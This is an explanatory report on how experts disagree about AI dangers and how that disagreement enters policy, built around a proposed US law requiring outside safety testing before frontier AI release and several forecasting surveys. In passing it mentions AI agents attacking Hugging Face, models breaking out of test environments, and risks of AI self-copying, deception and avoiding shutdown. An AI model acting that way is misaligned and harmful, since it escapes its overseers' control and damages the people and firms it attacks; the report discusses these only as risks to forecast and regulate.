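# Expert disagreement about AI dangers and how it enters policy decisions

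## The three judgements an AI policy decision needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the laws, regulations and public spending that governments use to try to shape how companies build AI systems and how people use them. Nearly every AI policy decision rests on forecasts. The experts on AI systems, AI companies and AI legislation are mostly different people, and they disagree both within and across these fields.

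One such decision is whether a legislature should require safety tests before a company releases a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill along these lines in September 2025, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would apply to any system whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, with testers about as skilled as a sophisticated attacker. Developers would have to take part and give the department their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a system learns in training) on request. A company that released a covered system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

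The bill has no pass mark, so a developer whose system did terribly in the tests would get a report on the risks and could still release the system. This appears deliberate. Under the purposes clause, the programme is there to supply Congress with data for later laws, and the Secretary of Energy would owe Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days.

Other proposals differ on this point. In June 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, that includes a mandatory government test before release. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the plan line by line. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the government testers could not block a release, and that the developer could release the model if the testers missed their deadline. The rival developer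 Anthropic (2026) argued the same month that there should ultimately be some way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk. California already has a milder rule, which requires developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments before they release a frontier model, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. This report uses "the testing bill" to mean the common idea behind the stricter versions, that no frontier system may be released until somebody outside the company has tested it.

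Whether the testing bill is a good idea depends partly on judgements about capability, adoption and legislative feasibility. Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. If no system of the next ten years could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, testing for that ability would take time and find nothing. Adoption is how widely and deeply firms, governments and the public use the systems. A dangerous system with fifty users leaves more time to build safeguards than one with fifty million. Legislative feasibility is the chance that a given law passes in a given period and that officials can then enforce it. A senator who judges capability and adoption correctly can still spend two years on a bill that the president vetoes, when a weaker one would have passed.

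Economists have drawn a similar distinction. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) criticises debates about AI and the economy for mixing up how capable the systems will become, how that will affect the economy, and which policies would be best. Its survey told respondents to judge capability alone and ignore any regulation or social resistance that might slow its use. It counted a capability as achieved only once a system matched humans on cost and reliability. That standard is sensible for an employer but too high for the testing bill, since a hacker who can try a thousand times needs the system to work only once.

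### Who knows what, and how soon they find out they were wrong

Machine-learning researchers and professional testers have the technical knowledge, which they draw from standardised tests, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and, increasingly, real incidents. Much of that knowledge is held within the companies that the bill would regulate. Khan notes that government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, but lacks access to the models, the newest testing methods and the developers' staff.

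How quickly these people learn of their mistakes varies widely with the question. A claim that no system will be able to do a particular task can be disproved by the next release, but a claim that a system is safe may go uncorrected for years, because a test that finds nothing may be a weak test. Some of the gravest risks have no agreed test. Khan lists loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of AI. Two researchers who disagree today about whether a system will "escape control" by 2028 could both claim in 2029 to have been right.

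The commercial knowledge is more scattered. Executives know their release plans, customers know what they will pay for, and economists know how earlier technologies spread. Their evidence comes from sales, usage logs, payroll data and history. On the history, Karger and colleagues cite work showing that even very powerful technologies can take decades to change aggregate economic figures. A forecast of a release date can be checked within months, but forecasts about the effects of wide use take much longer to check, and the results are less clear. One American research team found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish team that found a similar fall but no link to whether the employers had adopted AI. So even when employment falls as predicted, economists may not know whether AI caused it.

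For the testing bill, the commercial question is narrower and concerns how many people will be able to use the system before safeguards exist. The wording of the law still matters, because the Senate bill says a developer "deploys" a system as soon as anybody outside the company has access. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who is preparing a separate House bill with two Democrats, says she wants developers to show their work before systems "go into wide use". Wide use could come a week or a year after the first outside user, and only someone who knows the business can say which. In the same statement, her co-sponsor Sara Jacobs complains of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, which a rule that takes effect at release would come too late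 to prevent.

Legislators, their staff, lobbyists and law firms have the political knowledge, and much of it is counting votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats after the November 2026 elections. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, the minority's power to hold up a vote. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stricter rules, writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that President Trump opposes binding AI rules and that overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes are within reach but expects an override to be very hard. If every Democrat voted for the testing bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach a vote, and eleven Republican senators and about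 thirty House Republicans to survive a veto.

These specialists can find out very quickly that they were wrong. On 10 September 2026, Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the elections. By 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) could not say whether senators would even introduce a bill before the elections. Democrats then won, in Wiblin's words, "far more than anyone predicted". In early December, Congress still had no clear consensus on which core ideas a final law might contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing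 AI’s worst harms* (2026).

It takes much longer to learn whether officials can enforce a law. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022. Khan observes that, four years later, there is still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. Given that delay, some of the proposed timetables for AI look optimistic. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill built on company reports, outside verifiers and emergency orders, would give a new official 180 days to write rules for licensing the verifiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Anthropic wants independent evaluation to start within six months of a law's enactment, though it concedes that a mature set of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

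### Probabilities and conditions

Nobody can score the forecast "may be introduced as early as next week", because it fits a 10% chance and an 80% chance equally well. Numerical probabilities can be scored over many forecasts, because about seven in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen.

A conditional forecast is a probability or other estimate that assumes something else has happened. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expects the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, and by 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. Political forecasts are often conditional too. Wiblin guesses that changing Trump's mind, or overriding him, would take another event at least as shocking as the 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

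To see how the pieces fit, suppose (the numbers are invented) that an adviser gives the testing bill a 50% chance if there is such an incident in the next two years and 10% if there is none, and puts the chance of an incident at 25%. Her overall forecast has to be

0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.20.

If she also tells reporters that the bill has a 40% chance, she has contradicted herself, and one can show her where.

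When estimates are multiplied to find the chance that several events all happen, each estimate must assume that the earlier events have happened. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a dangerous capability within two years at 60%, and an industry analyst puts the chance of wide deployment before safeguards exist, given that capability, at 70%. The chance of both is 42%. To find the chance that this happens with no testing law in force, we need the adviser's estimate of the chance of a law given that dangerous systems are in wide use. Her 20% is an average over all futures, but a law is more likely in this one because incidents are more likely. If she would put the chance at 35%, the answer is 42% times 65%, or about 27%. Using her 20% instead would give about 34%.

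### From a forecast to a decision, and whose word to take

A legislator cannot decide how to vote from these figures alone. A policy judgement is a decision about what should be done, and it requires weighing gains and losses as well as beliefs about facts. Suppose every expert agrees that the testing bill would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% and delay useful products by three months. Because the bill lowers the chance by one percentage point, it is worth passing if the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as the delay. A legislator who thinks it would be 300 times as bad votes yes, and one who thinks it would be 50 times as bad votes no. Further testing of AI systems would not settle this disagreement, which is about how to weigh the two harms.

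Real bills mix estimates of risk with judgements about how much risk is acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside verifiers would assess whether a very large developer has reached "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, which the Office of Rep. Trahan defines as enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers can estimate the risk, but it is not obvious why they should also decide how much risk a given benefit is worth.

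A legislator cannot rerun the tests herself, so she will often defer, accepting someone's judgement because of who they are without checking the reasons. People do this with doctors and bridge engineers. Deference gets harder when the judgement covers several fields. AP reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. He has unusually good evidence about what AI systems can do, but his figure also depends on guesses about how the world will use them and how governments will respond, and his position gives him less of an advantage on those questions.

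An expert chain is a sequence of specialist judgements in which each person takes the previous one as given. The researcher tells the analyst that a dangerous capability will "probably" arrive within two years. The analyst assumes that it will, and reports that firms will probably deploy it widely. The legislative adviser assumes both and drafts legislation for an emergency. Using the numbers above, the researcher's and analyst's estimates combine to a 42% chance that the capability arrives in that time and is widely deployed.

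The alternative is to ask a generalist, who judges across all of these fields without specializing in most of them. Generalists know less about each link, but they can work through the whole calculation themselves. A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of accurate probability forecasts. Most people researchers call superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Karger and colleagues surveyed 38 superforecasters alongside their economists and AI specialists.

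### Three questions that often get run together

People say that "the experts disagree" about AI as if that were one problem. It can be at least three.

The simplest judgement is whether differing estimates can be combined. If one tester puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 20% and another puts it at 60%, a committee may want a single number. Combining several people's probabilities for the same event into one is called pooling. The plain average here is 40%, but other rules give different answers, and the right rule depends on factors such as whether the testers looked at the same evidence.

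Combining estimates with values is harder. A committee might agree on every probability but disagree about the ratio of 100 in the example above. Its members might also disagree about both the probabilities and the ratio, so that two of them support the testing bill for incompatible reasons. Some of the argument in Washington mixes estimates and values. In AP's account, Senator Bernie Sanders cites the warnings of knowledgeable people in arguing for a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities). Trump sees the industry as critical to global competition and the stock market. Each position combines a forecast with a view of what matters most, so disproving the forecast would not necessarily change the person's mind.

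A policy decision also needs a judgement about whether the people concerned will act together. Two developers might both think that three months of testing is wise, and each would do it if the other did. But each fears losing customers to the other, so neither tests. This is a coordination failure, an outcome that everyone involved likes less than one they could have reached by acting together. The developers already agree, so a forecaster has no disagreement to resolve. A law that binds both of them would help, which is one of the better arguments for the testing bill. Legislatures have similar problems. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. A committee chair who believes the warnings about AI and wants a strong law may still prefer no panel to one that somebody else runs.

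## What experts disagree about, and by how much

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has regularly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 members as much-cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at frontier AI companies and policy specialists. The researchers looked for the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

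On many questions, each forecaster gives a central estimate and a range, so the researchers can compare individual uncertainty with disagreement between forecasters. About 51% of the variation comes from differences between forecasters and 49% from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Some of the differences are very wide. For example, a quarter of the experts gave more than an 81% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave less than a 30% chance.

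Profession explains little of the disagreement among experts. Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, with small differences that were rarely statistically significant. Experts probably disagree about AI as much with others in their own profession as with those outside it. However, these early surveys mostly covered capability and adoption, and experts might divide differently over disasters.

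### Catastrophe forecasts under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI catastrophes in its ninth survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panel members estimated the chance that AI would cause one under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

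With slow progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. Two experts who both accepted these medians could therefore put the risk this century at 2% and 10%, if one was sure progress would be slow and the other was sure it would be rapid. They would disagree only about how fast AI capabilities would advance, and by 2030 they would know which of them was right.

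The written reasons also point to a disagreement about how governments would respond to AI disasters. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into passing protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median for "AI risk" therefore partly reflects forecasts about whether governments could pass such rules.

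Surveys like this are prone to framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (the pull of whatever number people see first), according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. LEAP has had such problems. Before members forecast what share of American working hours would involve generative AI by 2030, they saw a current figure of 2%, which Murphy and colleagues later replaced with 4.1%. The median forecast was 18%, and it is hard to say what it would have been if members had seen the higher figure.

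Another question asked panel members which scenario they thought the average member would choose in 2030 as the best description of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as if they were the experts' own probabilities for each scenario. The comments under its *Introducing LEAP* show that it revised the text after readers objected.

### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk. For each risk within their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to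 show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years.

The results look far more alarming than those of LEAP, whose median expert gave 1% by 2030 even with rapid progress. If companies and governments carry on as they are, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For "dangerous capabilities", such as deceiving people, designing weapons or spreading copies of itself, the average is 21.5%, falling to 12% if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions.

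Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophic". LEAP's definition requires something like 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to things like democracy. A separate LEAP question comes closer to that definition, asking about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031, which is a crude way to combine medians but good enough for this comparison. With closer definitions, the two panels no longer look twenty times apart.

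The Delphi panel still seems the more worried of the two, since its figure covers a single kind of risk and its threshold for deaths is much higher. Saeri and colleagues offer some reasons. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and the panellists rated only the risks they specialise in. The difference is also partly statistical, because the study reports averages, and a few very high estimates raise an average more than they raise a median.

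The experts' typical estimates clustered around "substantial" harm, which the scale illustrates with 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. They disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was. This disagreement complicates the decision on the testing bill, whose main purpose is to prevent catastrophes.

Saeri and colleagues also asked who is responsible for dealing with each risk. Most experts put the main responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They agreed less about some other groups, such as the companies that supply computing power. Saeri and colleagues call this disagreement largely normative, meaning it is about what people ought to do. More data would not settle whether a data-centre owner should answer for what AI agents do on its machines, because that depends on how far down the supply chain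 one thinks blame should reach.

This is the researchers' reading of the question, and the study did not measure it. Their definition of responsibility combines who ought to act, who can act and who contributes to the harm. Two experts could therefore give different ratings because one was thinking about duty and the other about ability.

### Whether sceptics know less

One popular explanation for disagreement about AI risk is that sceptics have not read the arguments. The study people are most likely to cite for this is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with technical terms from machine learning and AI safety.

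Field found that respondents fell into two clusters. Some see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

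People who knew the safety vocabulary were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Some 63% of respondents had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who claimed to know it at least fairly well. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it.

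The proposed explanation is that ignorance of AI safety makes people sceptical of the risks. Causation could just as easily run the other way, because people who worry about AI go and read about AI safety. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated is also weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

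Safety researchers could account for much of the −0.23 correlation, even if familiarity makes no difference among the other respondents. They made up 9% of the sample, ten people at most, and most of them came from the fellowship where Field did this research. They know the vocabulary because of their job, and they averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale for the "overstated" statement, compared with 3.27 for academics. Recomputing the correlation without them would be an easy check.

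Field's survey included a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI, and then rated the statements again. Their ratings barely changed. This is only weak evidence against the ignorance theory, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people got past it, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

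A sceptic could also apply the theory's reasoning to the most concerned respondents, who were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, and blame their worry on ignorance of how the systems work. Self-selection explains both patterns more simply. People learn the vocabulary of the subfield whose questions already seem important to them.

### Eight weeks of argument

A better test is to give sceptics plenty of time with the arguments and see if they change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023, and published the results in March 2024 in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why.

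Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community, a movement that takes AI risk seriously. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is not evidence of how far apart experts usually are.

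The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with the drop on the concerned side. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

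The Forecasting Research Institute tested four explanations for the gap. One was that participants had not engaged, or had not understood each other. This was probably not the reason, because participants spent many hours on the exercise and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that sceptics are unconvinced only because they haven't read the arguments, although most of these sceptics were generalists, unlike the machine-learning researchers in Field's sample.

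The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years. Participants tested this by looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Most of the disagreement about 2100 therefore did not come from different expectations about anything participants could identify before 2030.

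It is easy to read too much into that 5%. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a worried participant at 20% and a sceptic at 1% both think there is a 40% chance that testers will find these abilities. If the testers do, the two will move to 26% and 2.2%. If not, they will move to 16% and 0.2%. The gap of 19 points becomes either 23.8 or 15.8, and the weighted average of those is

0.4 × 23.8 + 0.6 × 15.8 = 19.0.

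That is exactly where they started. If two people agree on how likely each answer to a question is, they cannot expect learning the answer to bring them closer, because each has already allowed for the possible answers. The Institute makes a similar point, that if one question could be expected to remove a large disagreement, the disagreement would already be smaller. A particular result in 2030 could still change many people's minds.

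The Institute found more support for the explanation that the groups disagree about the long run. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, since over the next thousand years the concerned group put the chance of very bad outcomes at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%, which is close by the standards of this debate.

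The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews, which the Institute often found were behind their arguments. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

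Later surveys suggest that the split between specialists and superforecasters is less general than it appeared in the 2023 groups. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's experts and superforecasters mostly agree, with the experts expecting slightly more progress. In the 2026 survey, superforecasters put the chance of the smaller disaster by 2050 at 70%, while experts put it at 62%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP has also begun to repeat old questions, starting with one on AI's effect on society by 2040. The repeated questions should show who changes their mind and when.

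Most of the 2023 questions will not resolve until 2030. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face looks like a relevant demonstration, although breaking into a company is not the same as copying oneself or resisting shutdown.

### What public debates turn on

The collaboration took months of work by a small number of people. In *Why They Disagree* (first released December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to draw a similar map from existing conversations. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for places where the two speakers' premises contradicted each other. A "root"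 disagreement is one that would remain if the pair settled all the others.

| Topic | Causes | Forecasts | Present facts | Values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% | 11.1% |
| Jobs | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Human relationships | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 33.4% |

The percentages are shares of root disagreements, and disagreements about definitions make up the small remainder. On extinction and jobs, speakers disagree mainly about what will happen and what causes what. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists at opposite ends of the extinction debate, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

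The arguments on relationships are more about values, such as whether comfort from a chatbot is worth as much as comfort from a person. But this part of the sample is small, and its excess of value disagreements is not statistically significant. Only 26% of the opposing pairs on relationships had contradictory conclusions, compared with 82% on extinction.

Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and people do not always state their values. The researchers had the models fill in unstated premises. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, which is reassuring about the extraction but does not show whether the models sorted the disagreements correctly.

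I think the result is compatible with the Delphi finding that disagreement over responsibility is largely about values, because the two concern different questions. The podcast guests were mostly arguing about how dangerous AI is, and nobody on either side favoured extinction. The Delphi experts had to say who should act. Values matter more as the discussion moves from the danger to the policy, and one podcast pair disagreed about both causes and values. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread by themselves, which is a causal question, and about whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action on behalf of the losers, which is a question of values.

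### Which disagreements new evidence could shrink

Evidence can help most with disagreements about facts, including forecasts and causes. Koçak and colleagues expect forecasts to converge as evidence accumulates, and causal disputes to narrow through research and critical tests. But the evidence has to arrive before the decision. Experts on cybercrime can study past losses, while experts on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals have no such record of catastrophes. A dispute about 2100 could easily continue after everyone now in Congress has left office.

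Disagreements about definitions need clearer questions rather than more evidence. The gap between LEAP and the Delphi study shrank a great deal without anyone running an experiment. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that you know has a star on one side and might have one on three others. If someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, but if they ask how far a star is possible, you might say 4/6. Experts who give very different probabilities of catastrophe may likewise be answering different questions.

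Evidence cannot settle disagreements about values, but it can make them matter less. The legislator who voted against the testing bill did so because she thought a catastrophe would be only 50 times as bad as the delay. If better tests showed that the bill would cut the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points instead of one, it would be worth passing for anyone who put that ratio above about 33. She would then vote yes, as would her colleague who put it at 300, even though they still disagreed about the ratio. Similarly, people with very different estimates of the probability of catastrophe can support the same policy if even the lowest estimate is high enough to justify it. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

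Background assumptions are the hardest to change, because they affect how people interpret new evidence. Someone who expects the world to change slowly can treat an alarming incident as an exception, and someone who expects AI to replace us can treat a quiet year as luck. Eighty hours of argument hardly changed the sceptics' views. Evidence might be more persuasive, but only if both sides care about it, and the groups mostly wanted different kinds. The concerned participants' best questions tended to be about research on controlling AI, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems seizing power. Tests for dangerous capabilities were among the few things that mattered to both, and the Senate's testing bill would produce many more of them.

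## How capability, adoption and law affect one another

If government testers found a dangerous ability in a new AI system, some senators would probably be more willing to vote for a strict law, and the developer might withhold the system before Congress acted. Forecasters miss these effects if they estimate separate probabilities for capability, adoption and law and then multiply them.

### The joint forecast

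The earlier calculation for the testing bill multiplied three probabilities, each of which assumed the events before it. Serious harm adds a fourth. Let C be the arrival of a dangerous capability within some period, A its wide adoption, N the absence of an effective law, and H serious harm. Then

P(C, A, N and H) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(N | C, A) × P(H | C, A, N),

where the upright bar means "given". As an illustration with invented numbers, put the chance of the capability at 40%, wide adoption given the capability at 50%, no effective law given both at 70%, and serious harm given all three at 20%. The product is

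0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

As before, the political adviser's average over all futures would be the wrong third factor. If that average is a 90% chance of no law, using it gives 3.6%, which is almost 30% too high. Her 90% and 70% can still both be right. Dangerous and widely used systems exist in 20% of the possible futures (0.4 × 0.5), and the chance of no law in those is 70%. Her average is 90% if the chance of no law in all the other futures is 95%. She would then be giving a law a 30% chance if systems are dangerous and widely used, and a 5% chance otherwise.

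The factors can go in any order, so her 90% would be the right number if it came first. The technical and commercial specialists would then have to estimate the chance of a dangerous, widely used system given that no law has passed. Here that chance is 15.6% instead of 20%, and the final answer is still 2.8%. But few machine-learning researchers would know how to adjust a capability forecast for the absence of a law, so it is usually easier to ask the political adviser for the conditional estimate. Errors in the individual factors also build up when the factors are multiplied, whatever their order.

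The 2.8% covers only one route to harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had not first become a popular product, and harm can also occur when a law exists but fails. An estimate of the total risk would have to add these other routes.

### How each one changes the others

Incidents can lead to laws. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock-market plunge in which automated trading may have played a part. New curbs on trading followed, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Some respondents to the survey by Karger and colleagues reasoned similarly that Washington would do little about AI and jobs in the near term because AI had not yet caused enough disruption.

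The prospect of a law can also change what companies release. A developer that expects a strict rule might hold a system back to show that the rule is unnecessary, or release it early, before the rule takes effect. When Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, LEAP's forecasters drew opposite conclusions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Those who thought governments would soon restrict a release took the decision as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who thought restrictions were a long way off argued that voluntary restraint takes the place of government action. Both could be right, in which case withholding a model makes a law more likely by showing that the danger is real, and less likely by reducing the need for governments to act.

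Wide adoption of AI creates supporters of regulation among people who lose jobs or money to it, and opponents among firms that have rebuilt their work around it. One economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues found it hard to imagine a functioning democracy without "mass voting support" for redistribution if AI advanced quickly and far fewer people worked. But respondents expected the gains from AI to go mainly to the owners of capital, who would then have more money to spend on opposing redistribution.

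Governments can change capability too. One policy in the survey was a "Manhattan Project for AI", with federal spending of about $120 billion a year. One economist argued that it would raise growth partly by making rapid AI progress more likely. The median economist expected it to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth overall, but only 0.2 if rapid progress was already certain. The difference may arise because the project could not make certain progress any more likely, although other economists expected diminishing returns.

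Forecasters can avoid circularity among capability, adoption and law by putting dates on the events. In one such sequence, a capability arrives in 2027, an incident follows in 2028, Congress passes a law in 2029, and the law affects adoption in 2030. Each event then depends only on earlier ones, so the product formula still applies, with more factors to estimate.

### Pace of progress or effects of progress

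Karger and colleagues asked the same people about AI progress, its economic effects and the policies that might follow. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed five groups: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of invited experts completed it, so those who did may not be typical of their professions.

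Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45.0%.

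The economic forecasts vary less than one might expect from these descriptions. The median economist expected growth of about 2.0% a year to 2030 with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Economists expected larger effects on work. The share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one was 62.6% in early 2025. They expected it to fall to 58.3% by 2050, or to 55% with rapid progress. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall to 55%, around 10 million jobs, to AI.

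Economists might disagree about growth because they expect different AI systems or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. Cunningham, whom Karger and colleagues quote, argued in 2025 that the disagreement is mainly about the AI. To check, they took the economists' combined forecasts of growth to 2030 and divided up the variance, a measure of how spread out they are. The first step uses a standard identity:

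total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages.

They then split each part into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement between them.

| Source of variance | Own uncertainty | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Differences between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about how AI of a given capability would affect growth accounts for 16.1% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts, and disagreement about the pace of AI progress accounts for 0.3%. For forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, the figures are 39.7% and 0.2%. Most of the variance in both cases comes from each economist's own uncertainty, so the outcomes would still be hard to predict even if they all agreed.

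Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who both assume "rapid" progress may imagine different systems, perhaps one with good robots and one without. Some of the 16.1% could therefore be disagreement about capability after all. They think the effect is small, because respondents' written reasons suggested that they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

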